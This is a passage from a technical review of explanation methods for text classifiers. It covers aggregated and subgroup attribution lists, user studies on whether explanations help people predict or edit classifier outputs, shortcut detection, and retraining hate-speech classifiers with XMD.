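2. The program compares every word with a short description of each act in the message and assigns the word to the best match, or to several acts if they match almost equally well.
3. An attribution method scores the words. A phrase gets the average score of its words.
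4. For each act, the program combines the scores into one list for "AI" and one for "human", and stores the top entries.

When a new message arrives, the program looks up the lists for its acts and adds them together. If $A$ is the set of acts in the message and $c$ is the predicted label, a word or phrase $t$ gets

$$S(t)=\sum_{a\in A}s_{a,c}(t)$$

where $s_{a,c}(t)$ is its stored score for act $a$, or 0 if it isn't among the top entries. Suppose a message gives a destination and a number of travellers, and "any options?" has a score of 0.3 on one "AI" list and 0.2 on the other. It gets 0.5 for this message, even if the message doesn't contain it. The result describes how the classifier treats messages of this kind, so the system shows it alongside the attribution scores for the message itself.

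In one example, when customers stated their travel needs, the phrases that pointed to "AI" included "any options?" and "any recommendations?". The phrases that pointed to "human" stated the need directly or gave personal details, such as "my wife". The list for the whole dataset contained phrases that were influential overall but less relevant to the message.

The lists for dialogue acts did better than dataset-wide lists on the removal test, but part of the advantage may come from word frequency. Only words that occur in a message can be deleted from it, and a list chosen to fit the message is more likely to contain such words. The paper uses this kind of overlap to explain why scores were lower for messages predicted to be human, whose wording varies more. The test therefore shows that the lists are more relevant to individual messages, but it does not show how differently the classifier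 treats the same word in different acts.

In the reader survey, thirteen people each compared two explanations for four messages and preferred the system's report in 36 of the 52 cases (69%). The share was 71% among people without a background in how AI models make decisions and 67% among the others. The alternative was a table of raw attribution scores for words and acts, while the report also included an explanation in plain sentences and a picture of the top phrases. Readers may have preferred the report for the sentences alone. No participant compared grouped lists with a dataset-wide list, and a preference doesn't show that readers understood the classifier better.

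The groups also depend on the model that identifies the acts, and that model can make mistakes. Running it took 0.8 seconds per message on one dataset and 3.5 seconds on the other, longer than any other step.

A language model can also define the groups. Ravuru and Srivastava use one to propose surface patterns, written as short programs that return true or false for any text. The texts for which a program returns true form a group with an exact definition, and the same program can find further members in new data. This method can only find patterns that the language model proposes, whereas clustering can reveal patterns that nobody expected.

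### Methods tested on tables instead of text

Three recent methods offer other ways to build groups, but none of their experiments used running text.

*CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for cohorts, groups of examples with similar features and similar explanations. The researchers object to averaging existing scores within a group because SHAP and LIME also run the model on inputs unlike those in the group, so the model's behaviour on those inputs can affect the group's explanation. Their program recalculates the scores using only the examples in the group, forms new groups from the new scores, and repeats this until the result stops improving.

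They tested it on invented patients, bike rentals and images of handwritten digits. In one test, they randomized some of the model's predictions outside a group and measured how much the group's explanation changed. For bike rentals, the change was 0.50 on their scale, compared with at least 2.5 for the other methods. However, *Regional Explanations* (2026), which describes a similar approach, found that recalculating importance within each cluster made little difference.

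Recalculation could hide the words that a group of texts has in common. When SHAP takes its replacement values only from the group, a feature that is the same in every member gets a score of 0. All "redirect talk:" comments contain those two words, so the words would score 0 in their own group, although the reviewer needs to see them.

Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, choose a few explanations to stand for hundreds. They treat each explanation as a small model $g_i$ that can also predict the classifier's output for other examples. For a set $S$ of explanations, the average error is

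$$L(S)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\min_{i\in S}\ell\bigl(g_i(x_j),\hat y_j\bigr)$$

where $\hat y_j$ is the classifier's prediction for example $x_j$ and $\ell$ measures the error. Each example counts only the explanation that fits it best, and this choice also divides the examples into groups. Like submodular pick, the program is greedy, but it judges explanations by how well they predict the output instead of by the words they cover.

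On most of the twelve datasets, about five explanations were as accurate as the full set of 500. On census data, a single linear model predicted the classifier's output for new people better than the full set did, so dividing the data into groups isn't always worthwhile.

The dataset closest to text was Spambase, which describes 4,601 emails by 57 numbers each. According to SCI2S's *Spambase data set*, 48 of these are the frequencies of particular words. Every email therefore has a value in every column. A LIME explanation of ordinary text, however, has coefficients only for the words in the document it explains, so it would predict poorly for a review with different words.

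*ProToMEx* (Georgara, Valoor and Ramchurn, 2026) lets one prediction belong to several groups. It uses a topic model, a method developed to find themes in collections of documents. The model describes each theme as a set of word probabilities and each document as a mixture of themes. To apply it to tables, *ProToMEx* turns each row into an artificial document whose "words" are the row's values and the classifier's predicted label. A topic then combines values that often occur together with a label. For example, a loan refusal could belong partly to a topic for low income with high debt and partly to one for unstable employment.

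After training, an explanation takes about one millisecond, compared with 23 to 37 milliseconds for LIME on the four public datasets. But the topics come from values that occur together, not from attribution scores, so they can include values that the classifier ignores. For loan applications, they contained 9.6 features on average, while SHAP found only 5.3 influential. They can also leave out features that matter, and in the lung-cancer data they missed an average of four of the ten that SHAP found influential. Georgara and colleagues haven't yet tested the method with users.

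### More lists, fewer occurrences and unstable groups

Subgroup explanations take longer to read. With two labels, five clusters per label and 20 words per cluster, a reviewer has to read 200 entries instead of 20. With 20 labels, there would be 2,000. The dialogue-act system shows only the lists that fit the current message, but someone auditing the whole classifier would still have to read them all.

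Each average also rests on fewer occurrences. If a word's scores in group $g$ have a standard deviation of $\sigma_g$ and the group contains $n_g$ independent occurrences, the uncertainty of its mean, called the standard error, is

$$\mathrm{SE}_g=\frac{\sigma_g}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

Suppose a word occurs 100 times and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, so their mean has a standard error of 0.04. If the occurrences are divided evenly into four groups and the scores vary as much within each group as they do overall, the standard error of each group's mean is 0.08. It stays at 0.04 only if the standard deviation within each group falls to 0.2, which requires the groups to account for three quarters of the variance.

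A minimum count per cluster can remove a rare word from every list. For example, a word with 40 occurrences spread evenly over 20 clusters has two in each, which is below a minimum of five.

Clusters based on attribution scores look distinct by construction. K-means groups reviews together because rating tokens such as "3" and "10" scored high in them, so these tokens are bound to top that cluster's list. K-means would also divide random scores into clusters with different top words. Other evidence is therefore needed to show that the classifier relies on the pattern, such as how its predictions change when the ratings are removed.

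The groups may also change with the settings. When Ebert and colleagues used 20 clusters instead of 5, their best cluster for numerical ratings still had a precision of 0.98, and its recall fell only from 0.50 to 0.47. In the version with word embeddings, the same increase lowered recall from 0.53 to 0.22.

Other clusterings vary between runs even with the same settings. Meng and colleagues ran their program repeatedly and compared the groups with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The index averaged between 0.33 and 0.44 on their three datasets. A method that splits the data by simple rules gave identical groups every time for bike rentals and digits, and scored 0.47 for the invented patients.

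*One note in three* (2026) gives an example with text, although it clustered the texts themselves rather than attribution scores. The texts described problems in medical notes written by AI systems. Three runs that differed only in their random starting point produced 17, 20 and 21 clusters, with an average adjusted Rand index of 0.73. Across 24 combinations of settings, the number of clusters ranged from 17 to 54, and the largest group, on allergies and medication, stayed whole in only one combination.

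A reviewer can reduce this problem by using clusters only to find a pattern and then writing an exact test for it. Ebert and colleagues wrote search patterns for phrases such as "3 out of 10" and "4 stars", and found that 245 reviews contained ratings and that the cluster included only half of them. Such a test selects the same reviews every time, and the reviewer can then use an ExSum rule to check how the scores behave in all of them.

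## What reviewers detect with each kind of explanation

Even an accurate explanation is of little use if the person who reads it learns nothing about the classifier. What a reviewer needs to learn depends on the task:

- predicting which label the classifier will give a new document
- changing the classifier's output by editing a document
- noticing a shortcut that nobody has pointed out
- judging how many documents a shortcut affects
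- explaining one disputed decision, such as the removal of a post

People can do well at one of these and badly at another. Someone who knows that a classifier treats "Chicago" as a sign of a fake hotel review can make a review look more genuine to the classifier by deleting the word. But they may be unable to predict the label of a new review, because that depends on how the classifier weighs "Chicago" against a hundred other words.

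### Predicting the classifier's output

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates. One neural network labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

In one of Hase and Bansal's two tests, participants studied 16 examples with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for new examples. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and made the same predictions again. In the other test, participants saw an input, the classifier's prediction for it and an altered version of the input. They predicted the output for the altered version with and without an explanation of the original prediction. Hase and Bansal balanced the examples so that participants couldn't succeed just by giving the correct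 label.

The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, across both tests. The number after ± is half the width of the 95% confidence interval.

| Explanation | Film-review sentences (62.7% correct without it) | Census records (70.7% correct without it) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Most similar typical example | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
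| Step-by-step edits that reverse the prediction | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| All four combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME on census records produced a clear gain. The intervals for text are wide enough to include a ten-point gain from LIME, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations of text are useless. Some participants said it was hard to remember what they had learned from the examples.

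Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME got the highest average rating on text, 4.8, although it raised accuracy by only one point. A rating of 5 instead of 4 on text was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so the ratings gave no evidence that people can tell which explanations help them. Preference surveys, such as the one on explanations for dialogue acts, are therefore weak evidence of understanding.

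*Best of both worlds* (2021) compared the two kinds of explanation in a study of 78 people who predicted the output of an image classifier. Accuracy was 69% without explanations, 65% with explanations of the whole classifier, and 82% with explanations of both the classifier and each image. No group saw only the explanations of single images, so the gain may come from those alone. Explaining the same image that people are tested on can also give away the prediction. Hase and Bansal avoided this by testing people on different examples from the ones they explained.

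Some researchers test explanations on language models because studies with people are expensive. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave four fairly small language models explanations of text classifiers and had them predict the classifiers' outputs. The explanations included LIME scores, written reasons and "concepts", which are groups of related words that describe what a classifier has learned. The explanations slightly improved predictions for three of the models, but not for Llama 3.1 8B.

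The language models seemed to be solving the classification task themselves. The classifier was wrong on half of the test documents, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, the models scored above 70% when given only the task and the label names, so they must also have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors. The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference. In a task with the labels "dentist", "physician" and "surgeon", one method described "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. The average score was 71.2% with either explanation.

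Replacing the label names with "Class_1" and "Class_2" prevents this, but an "explanation" that only revealed the name behind each number then scored higher than every real concept method. Poché and colleagues don't conclude that the models ignored the explanations, and stronger models might use them better. But a language model's score can't yet replace evidence that a human reviewer would understand the classifier.

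### Changing the output of a hotel-review classifier

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let participants experiment with the classifier, whose task was to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are right only about 60% of the time, while logistic regression reached 87.8% and BERT 89.8%. Participants therefore had few useful expectations of their own about which words matter.

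The 173 crowd workers were in seven groups of 23 to 25. Each worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews. For each review, they guessed the classifier's prediction, then had three minutes to edit the review to make the classifier less confident in its prediction. They saw the new prediction after each edit. They could shorten "My husband and I" to "We", but they couldn't change the experience the review described, for instance by adding that the staff was unfriendly. Explanations appeared only for the training reviews, after the guess.

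For logistic regression, the explanation highlighted words according to the classifier's own coefficients. For BERT, one group saw LIME scores, another saw integrated gradients, and two more saw weights from a linear model. Arora and colleagues trained this model to reproduce BERT's predictions on about 13,700 additional hotel reviews they collected, and it agreed with BERT on 88.2% of them. A word has the same weight in this model wherever it occurs. One of the two groups saw only highlights based on these weights, and the other also saw a list of the 20 strongest words for each label.

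The table gives each group's results, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. The fall in confidence is in percentage points.

| Classifier and explanation | Correct guesses, % | Fall in confidence, training | Fall in confidence, test | Predictions reversed, training, % | Predictions reversed, test, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, none | 53.1 (50.0–57.0) | 8.0 (7.0–9.0) | 5.9 (4.3–7.8) | 8.2 (5.4–11.6) | 15.0 (10.8–19.4) |
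| Logistic regression, coefficients | 54.5 (51.0–58.0) | 21.3 (19.5–23.1) | 8.9 (7.2–10.6) | 36.7 (24.8–49.3) | 16.0 (10.8–21.6) |
| BERT, none | 57.1 (54.0–61.0) | 10.7 (8.6–12.8) | 9.2 (6.6–11.9) | 15.0 (11.6–18.8) | 12.4 (7.6–18.1) |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4 (53.0–60.0) | 10.2 (8.2–12.3) | 6.1 (4.1–8.2) | 14.4 (10.5–19.5) | 7.7 (4.4–11.3) |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6 (54.0–60.0) | 16.5 (14.0–19.2) | 10.4 (7.7–13.3) | 23.6 (19.4–28.0) | 13.6 (8.2–19.3) |
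| BERT, linear imitation | 60.5 (57.0–64.0) | 22.6 (19.7–25.6) | 14.9 (11.6–18.4) | 32.2 (27.1–37.3) | 21.3 (15.7–27.4) |
| BERT, linear imitation and word list | 55.7 (51.0–60.0) | 29.9 (26.8–33.0) | 23.6 (19.7–27.6) | 40.6 (32.0–49.6) | 31.6 (23.2–40.8) |

No explanation clearly improved the guesses, which stayed close to chance. This was true even for logistic regression, whose coefficients describe the classifier exactly.

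The groups differed more in editing. They also saw different reviews, so Arora and colleagues estimated each explanation's effect with a statistical model that accounts for this. The next table shows how much further confidence fell with each explanation than with no explanation.

| Explanation | Training, explanation visible | Test, explanation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression coefficients | +13.8 (7.6 to 19.9) | +2.9 (−0.2 to 6.0) |
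| BERT, LIME | −0.3 (−6.4 to 5.7) | −2.9 (−8.6 to 2.8) |
| BERT, integrated gradients | +6.7 (0.7 to 12.6) | +1.0 (−4.6 to 6.6) |
| BERT, linear imitation | +11.7 (5.7 to 17.7) | +5.0 (−0.7 to 10.7) |
| BERT, linear imitation and word list | +19.1 (13.3 to 25.0) | +14.3 (8.7 to 19.9) |

Integrated gradients helped people only while they could see the highlights, and LIME didn't help them. After the explanations were removed, only the group that had seen the word list did clearly better than the group that had never seen explanations. The word-list group also reversed more predictions, by 18.7 percentage points (interval 10.8 to 26.6). Arora and colleagues describe the test result for logistic regression as significant at the 5% level, but their interval for it includes zero.

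LIME failed even though participants used its highlights. The first word they replaced was among the top fifth of LIME's highlighted words 67% of the time, but these edits lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by the other methods.

The word list has two likely advantages. Highlights can only mark words already in the review, while a list also suggests words to add. In the test reviews, 18.2% of insertions contained a word from the list. The list also stayed the same throughout the training reviews, so it was probably easier to remember than highlights that changed with every review.

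This is good evidence for showing people a list, but only indirect evidence for lists of averaged attribution scores. Arora and colleagues got the weights by fitting one linear model to BERT's predictions on thousands of reviews, without explaining any of those predictions individually. Averaging LIME's scores over all the reviews could produce a different list, which no group saw. The explanations shown to the LIME group and the word-list group therefore differed in both scope and method, so comparing the groups doesn't isolate the effect of either.

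### Noticing an unknown shortcut

The participants in the hotel study knew they were looking for influential words, but a reviewer who checks a new classifier may not know whether it has a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so that the classifier learned to rely on it.

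In a user study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some of them knew that it might rely on a shortcut. Each participant saw either one of three kinds of explanation or only the predictions. The first kind was an attribution map, which highlights influential parts of the image. The second measured how much the classifier relied on concepts that a person had chosen in advance, such as stripes. The third showed the most influential training images.

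| Explanation | Median rating of the faulty classifier, no warning | Median rating of the faulty classifier, after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 3 | 3 |
| Chosen concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people less enthusiastic about the faulty classifier, but the only people who rejected it were those who had been warned and had seen the concepts.

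Attribution maps can also raise false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely a map matched an ideal one that highlights only the tag. For integrated gradients on dog-breed images, the similarity was 0.79 when the classifier relied on the tag and 0.77 when it didn't, so seeing the tag highlighted would have told a reviewer almost nothing about whether the classifier relied on it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure the detection of unknown shortcuts and argues that some explanations may reveal them.

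These results may not carry over to text, where a reviewer can read the highlighted words and easily delete one to check its effect. But with text too, a reviewer who doesn't know the shortcut can't search for examples that contain it. This is the main argument for a ranked list, which covers every word in the dataset.

Research on debugging text classifiers has mostly used instance-level explanations. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, reviewed 15 studies of people using explanations to find and fix faults in NLP models. Ten studies used only explanations of single predictions, two used only explanations of the whole model, and three used both. One of the whole-model tools worked better for obvious faults, such as gender bias in detecting abusive language, than for subtle ones, such as differences between reviews of different types of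 product. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni knew of no debugging study that used explanations for groups of predictions.

### Finding shortcuts in a list of influential words

A shortcut can be on a ranked list and still be hard to notice among legitimate words. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, built a procedure to separate the two:

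1. Average each word's attention weights in a BERT classifier, with a penalty for rare words, and rank the words.
2. Do the same on a second dataset for the same task, and move up the words that matter much more in the first. "Great" should matter in reviews of both films and restaurants, but "Spielberg" only in reviews of films.
3. Replace each remaining word with similar words and keep those whose replacement changes the classifier's accuracy. This removes legitimate words that are specific to one dataset, such as "delicious".

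In one kitchen review, changing "bread" to "loaf" turned the prediction from negative to positive, although the meaning hardly changed.

Three crowd workers then read sentences containing each word and decided whether the word determined the sentiment. If it didn't, it counted as a shortcut. The table shows how many of the top ten words were shortcuts after each step.

| Reviews | Averaged weights | After comparing datasets | After replacing words |
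|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Yelp | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Amazon kitchen products | 7 | 10 | 10 |

For film reviews, the plain averages ranked words such as "terrific" and "impeccable" highest, so a reviewer who read only the top ten would have seen nothing wrong. Only 2% of the top 50 words were shortcuts, compared with 32% after all three steps. For kitchen products, brand names such as "Cuisinart" were near the top from the start. After the last step, integrated gradients and attention weights gave similar results.

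These numbers measure how many of the listed words were shortcuts, but not how many shortcuts the lists missed. Wang and colleagues could check for missed shortcuts in one case, a classifier trained on biased data to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies. Of the 12 gendered words it was not supposed to use, such as "she" and "mr", six were in the top ten and nine in the top 50. The crowd workers also judged words that a program had picked out for them, and nobody tested whether a reviewer reading an ordinary list would suspect the right words.

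Ravuru and Srivastava object that comparing datasets works only if one of them lacks the shortcut. This is rarely true when the shortcut comes from a labelling method that both datasets share.

Their own experiment on toxic comments shows how a short list can miss an important group of shortcuts. The ten words with the strongest statistical link to a label were all insults, and none referred to any of the eight demographic groups that the dataset tracks. The patterns that their language model proposed without seeing the labels covered every group except "male" and "female". Although the ten words came from the data rather than from attribution scores, an averaged list could have the same weakness, because insults such as "stupid" also appeared on Ebert and colleagues' list of aggregated scores for their toxicity classifier.

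Someone who notices a strange word may still not know why it is predictive. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, used the same hotel reviews as Arora and colleagues. They chose 30 words that a logistic regression consistently associated with genuine or fake reviews, and asked four language models to suggest why. For "Chicago", the suggested reason was that fake reviews tend to use prominent place and brand names. Adding the suggested patterns to the language models' instructions raised their accuracy at recognising fake reviews by two to five percentage points.

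Qu and colleagues also had one of these models suggest patterns after reading 60 sample reviews instead of the word list. The patterns based on the list worked better. This supports starting from words that matter across a dataset, but the sample reviews had no attribution scores, so this wasn't a comparison of the list with instance-level explanations. The better accuracy shows that the patterns exist in the reviews, but not that the classifier relies on them.

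### Judging how widespread a shortcut is

Zhou and colleagues point out that when people say a classifier relies on a shortcut, they usually mean that it does so in general, not just in the examples they have seen. Developers often base such claims on averages. Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten people who had experience with explanation tools, and all ten used rankings by absolute mean, although the interviews weren't specifically about rankings. They used them to get an overview, check a model against their expectations, choose features to examine and explain the model to others. Some knew that such a ranking can hide a rare feature with a large effect.

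Seven of the ten took part in a second study, which used the models that predict income and the risk of dying. They first saw the usual ranking and plots of the individual scores, and described what the model had learned. They then also saw the rankings by range, typical range and top-three frequency.

The extra rankings made participants less certain. One said, "I'm not sure which one to trust", and another said they had become less sure of how important each feature was. Most had based their first answers on three to five top features. The plots already showed how much the scores varied, but this hadn't made participants cautious.

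The doubt was justified in at least one case. A participant had listed capital gain as influential because of its high absolute mean, but then saw that it was in the top three less often than its mean rank suggested and concluded that a few outliers had raised the average. Five of the seven participants used such disagreements between rankings to look for new insights or faults. Another participant followed up on a ranking and found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly realistic.

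All participants saw the usual ranking first, and there was no comparison group that just spent more time with it. The study also had no task with a known answer, such as estimating the share of people affected by a feature. It therefore shows that several rankings can correct overconfidence, but not that they lead to accurate estimates. For text, a reviewer can get an estimate more directly by deleting a suspicious word from every document that contains it and counting how many predictions change.

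### Explaining one disputed decision

Reviewers can use an instance-level explanation to choose which words to test for a single decision. *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* describes an Amazon review that a BERT classifier correctly labelled negative with high confidence. LIME's top words included "back", "anything" and "through". Removing some of the top words changed the prediction to positive, although the review still contained "too slow" and "give up". Adding "back", "through" and "anything" to a positive review changed its prediction to negative.

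The paper automates the first part of this check with a program that tests whether the top words are related in meaning to the label. The program's results matched human judgements of about 8,000 predictions much more often than results based on the classifier's confidence did. But the program can't assess wrong predictions, which people are more likely to dispute.

It is less clear whether an explanation helps people understand a single decision without such experiments. The closest evidence is Hase and Bansal's test with altered inputs, in which participants saw an explanation of the original prediction. Across text and census records, accuracy rose by 5.3 ± 10.6 points with LIME and 5.7 ± 7.9 points with anchors, so neither gain was clear. Showing the most similar typical example raised accuracy by 9.5 ± 8.6 points.

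The classifier labeled one of the sentences, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", as positive, and the anchor was "bittersweet". The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The anchor therefore gave participants no information about the new prediction, which was negative.

A moderator who reviews a disputed decision also has to judge whether the label is right. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which people classified texts with help from an AI system. In the experiment on deceptive texts, explanations contained useful information that people lacked, but in the one on sentiment, most added almost nothing to what people could work out themselves. Explanations may therefore be more useful to a moderator when the right label is hard to see from the text.

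In the next table, "tested" means people used this kind of explanation for the task in an experiment. "Argued" means researchers offered reasons or examples without such an experiment, and "unknown" means the studies discussed so far provide neither.

| Task | Instance-level explanation | Task-level explanation | Subgroup explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | Tested: no clear gain on text | Tested with linear weights, not averaged scores: no clear gain | Unknown |
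| Changing the output | Tested: integrated gradients helped only while visible, LIME didn't help | Tested with linear weights, not averaged scores: clear gain with a word list | Unknown |
| Noticing an unknown shortcut | Tested on images only: people didn't reject the faulty classifier | Argued: a list covers the whole dataset, but legitimate words can crowd out shortcuts | Argued: one cluster isolated reviews with numerical ratings |
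| Judging how widespread a shortcut is | Argued: this takes a large random sample | Argued: counts and several statistics reduce overconfidence | Argued: an exact test can find every document with the pattern |
| Explaining one disputed decision | Tested: no clear gain from LIME or anchors in predicting the effect of an edit | Argued: an average may not apply to the document | Argued: documents with similar explanations can suggest a reason |

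## Correcting a classifier from one document or from one word

A reviewer who has found a shortcut still has to remove it from the classifier. Editing the network by hand is impractical, because nobody can tell which of its millions of weights make it react to "muslims". Most methods retrain the classifier with an added instruction about which words should matter less. The instruction covers one document if the reviewer gives it while reading a single explanation, and every document that contains the word if the reviewer gives it in a ranked list of words.

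### Marking a word in XMD

XMD, the debugging tool by Lee and colleagues, lets users correct a classifier from one document or from one word. The instance view shows the true and predicted labels, and clicking a word there opens a menu with "add", "remove" and "reset". In the post that calls all Muslims terrorists, the reviewer would click "muslims" and choose "remove".

This view shows only documents that the classifier labelled correctly. The reviewer judges which words support the true label, but the word scores are for the predicted label. If the two labels differed, the feedback would reinforce the classifier's mistake.

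The task view lists words by their average score. Clicking "muslims" opens all the training documents that contain it, so the reviewer can check several contexts before deciding. One of these documents is a harmless sentence about the difference between Muslims and terrorists, which the classifier labels as hate. "Remove" applies to all of these documents, whether or not the prediction was correct, because the word should not count towards either label. "Add" applies only where the prediction was correct.

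XMD then retrains the classifier to minimise

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+L_{\text{ER}}$$

The first term penalises wrong labels. The second, called explanation regularisation, penalises the distance between each word's attribution score $\phi_i$ and a target score $t_i$. The target is 0 for a removed word and 1 for an added word, while unmarked words keep their current scores as targets. For a document with $n$ words, users can choose between the mean squared error and the mean absolute error:

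$$L_{\text{MSE}}=\frac1n\sum_i(\phi_i-t_i)^2\qquad L_{\text{MAE}}=\frac1n\sum_i|\phi_i-t_i|$$

In Lee and colleagues' illustration, "muslims" has a score of 0.75 in a post of 12 words. Removing it creates a squared error of 0.047 or an absolute error of 0.063. If retraining lowers the score to 0.1, the squared error falls to 0.0008 and hardly affects training. The absolute error falls only to 0.008, and its effect on the score stays equally strong until the score reaches 0.

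Suppose 500 training documents contain the word. Marking it in the list gives it a target of 0 in all 500, while marking it in one document sets that target only there. Retraining may still lower the word's score in the other 499, because the same network processes all of them, but the loss does not require this.

### Results with simulated feedback

Lee and colleagues tested XMD on BigBird, a relative of BERT that accepts longer texts. They simulated the reviewers' feedback. For the instance-level test, they used existing annotations of the words that justify the sentiment of each sentence in SST, a set of film-review sentences. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in percent on SST and on three datasets it was not trained on.

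| Correction | SST | Amazon products | Yelp restaurants | Movies (long reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4 | 89.1 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| Squared error | 94.7 | 88.4 | 91.8 | 94.5 |
| Absolute error | 94.0 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 94.0 |

The largest gain is 12.5 percentage points, on Movies (from 82.0 to 94.5), which is a relative increase of about 15%. No result in the published tables matches the abstract's claim of improvements of "up to 18%".

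Part of the gain on Movies may also be luck. Lee and colleagues report no standard deviations, but Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained the same type of model on SST three times in *ER-TEST*, the source of XMD's loss. Without correction, the model's accuracy on Movies averaged 89.8%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so a run at 82.0% would not be unusual. With a gradient method and instance-level annotations, the squared error raised the average only to 90.0%, while the absolute error raised it to 95.5%.

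For the task-level test, they trained a classifier on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and applied "remove" to a list of group names. They tried the correction on all documents, on only those the classifier had labelled correctly, and on only those it had labelled incorrectly. The Gab Hate Corpus (GHC) is a set of posts from Gab.

| Documents corrected | Error measure | Stormfront | HatEval | GHC | Latent Hatred |
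|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.5 | 88.2 | 64.5 | 67.2 |
| Correct predictions | Squared | 89.2 | 90.1 | 62.3 | 67.9 |
| Correct predictions | Absolute | 89.1 | 90.1 | 59.3 | 64.9 |
| Incorrect predictions | Squared | 88.9 | 86.3 | 67.9 | 70.3 |
| Incorrect predictions | Absolute | 89.3 | 88.8 | 64.2 | 67.6 |
| All | Squared | 90.0 | 88.4 | 63.8 | 67.0 |
| All | Absolute | 89.7 | 86.9 | 66.5 | 70.2 |

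No setting improved accuracy on all four datasets. On GHC, accuracy ranged from 59.3% to 67.9%, and only two of the six settings beat the uncorrected classifier. The last two rows are closest to what the "remove" button does, but the datasets that benefit differ between them. Accuracy counts both false alarms and missed hate as errors, so the table doesn't show whether the classifier still flags harmless posts because of group names.

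These experiments can't show which scope works better, because one used sentiment and the other hate speech. Joshi and colleagues did compare the two on sentiment. For the task-level version, they marked all words from two sentiment dictionaries as important throughout the training data. With the gradient method and the absolute error, the task-level and instance-level versions scored almost the same: 95.8% and 95.5% on Movies, 94.1% and 94.6% on Yelp, and 92.0% each on Amazon.

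The task-level version did worse on artificial sentences designed to test particular skills, such as handling negation or typing errors. Several instance-level variants had a lower average failure rate than the uncorrected model, but only one task-level variant did. The comparison also concerns words that should matter, and sentiment words such as "terrible" usually keep their meaning from one review to the next. It therefore provides little evidence about removing a group name, whose role changes with the sentence.

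### Words that matter only in context

Setting a group name's importance to zero everywhere also removes its influence where the name is part of what makes a post hateful. Suppose a classifier gives a 0.9 probability of being hateful to posts that contain both a group name and "vermin". It gives 0.3 to posts that contain "vermin" but no group name, since they may be about rats, and 0.1 to all other posts. A moderator would want roughly these probabilities.

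The name's Shapley value is (0 + 0.6)/2 = +0.30 in a post with both words and 0 in a post with the name alone. A target of 0 in every document therefore penalises this classifier for a correct judgement. If retraining removed the name's influence completely, the classifier would treat an attack on people the same way as a complaint about rats.

The severity of this problem depends on the attribution method. Kennedy and colleagues also pushed the scores of group names towards zero in training, but they averaged each score over varied surrounding words. If most of the sampled words are harmless, the name's score in the example is already close to 0, so the penalty is small. In their experiments, this training greatly reduced false alarms on news articles, and the classifier detected hate in Gab posts as well as before or better. Insulting and dehumanising words gained importance. XMD's gradient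 scores describe a word in its actual sentence, so they lack the protection that averaging provides.

Newer systems still make both kinds of error. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that "jews", "gay" and "disabled" were among the words that contributed most to false alarms by commercial moderation services. The same services missed hate that was only implied, where the group name may be one of the few cues. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested large language models on hateful sentences that were identical except for the group. Hy4 missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than it missed the same sentences about six other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM, and a review of false alarms alone would not reveal these differences.

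Correcting one word across all documents can also be too narrow, because other words may carry the same information. *Bias in Bios* (2019) deleted first names and 11 words such as "she" and "mr" from every biography before training classifiers to predict occupations. It then examined how a classifier used the remaining words as proxies for gender.

### The cost of correcting documents one at a time

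Correcting single documents avoids the problem with context, since the reviewer can remove "muslims" from the reasons for one prediction and keep it for another, but it takes time. Lee and colleagues had two graduate students annotate 50 documents, using XMD for some and conventional labelling for others. In conventional labelling, annotators mark the important words without seeing the classifier's scores. A document took about 60 seconds with XMD and about 110 seconds without it.

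At 60 seconds each, correcting a word in 500 documents would take more than eight hours. In the task view, the same correction takes one click, plus the time to read enough documents to justify it. Lee and colleagues didn't time the task view, and two annotators are too few to show how much speed varies between people.

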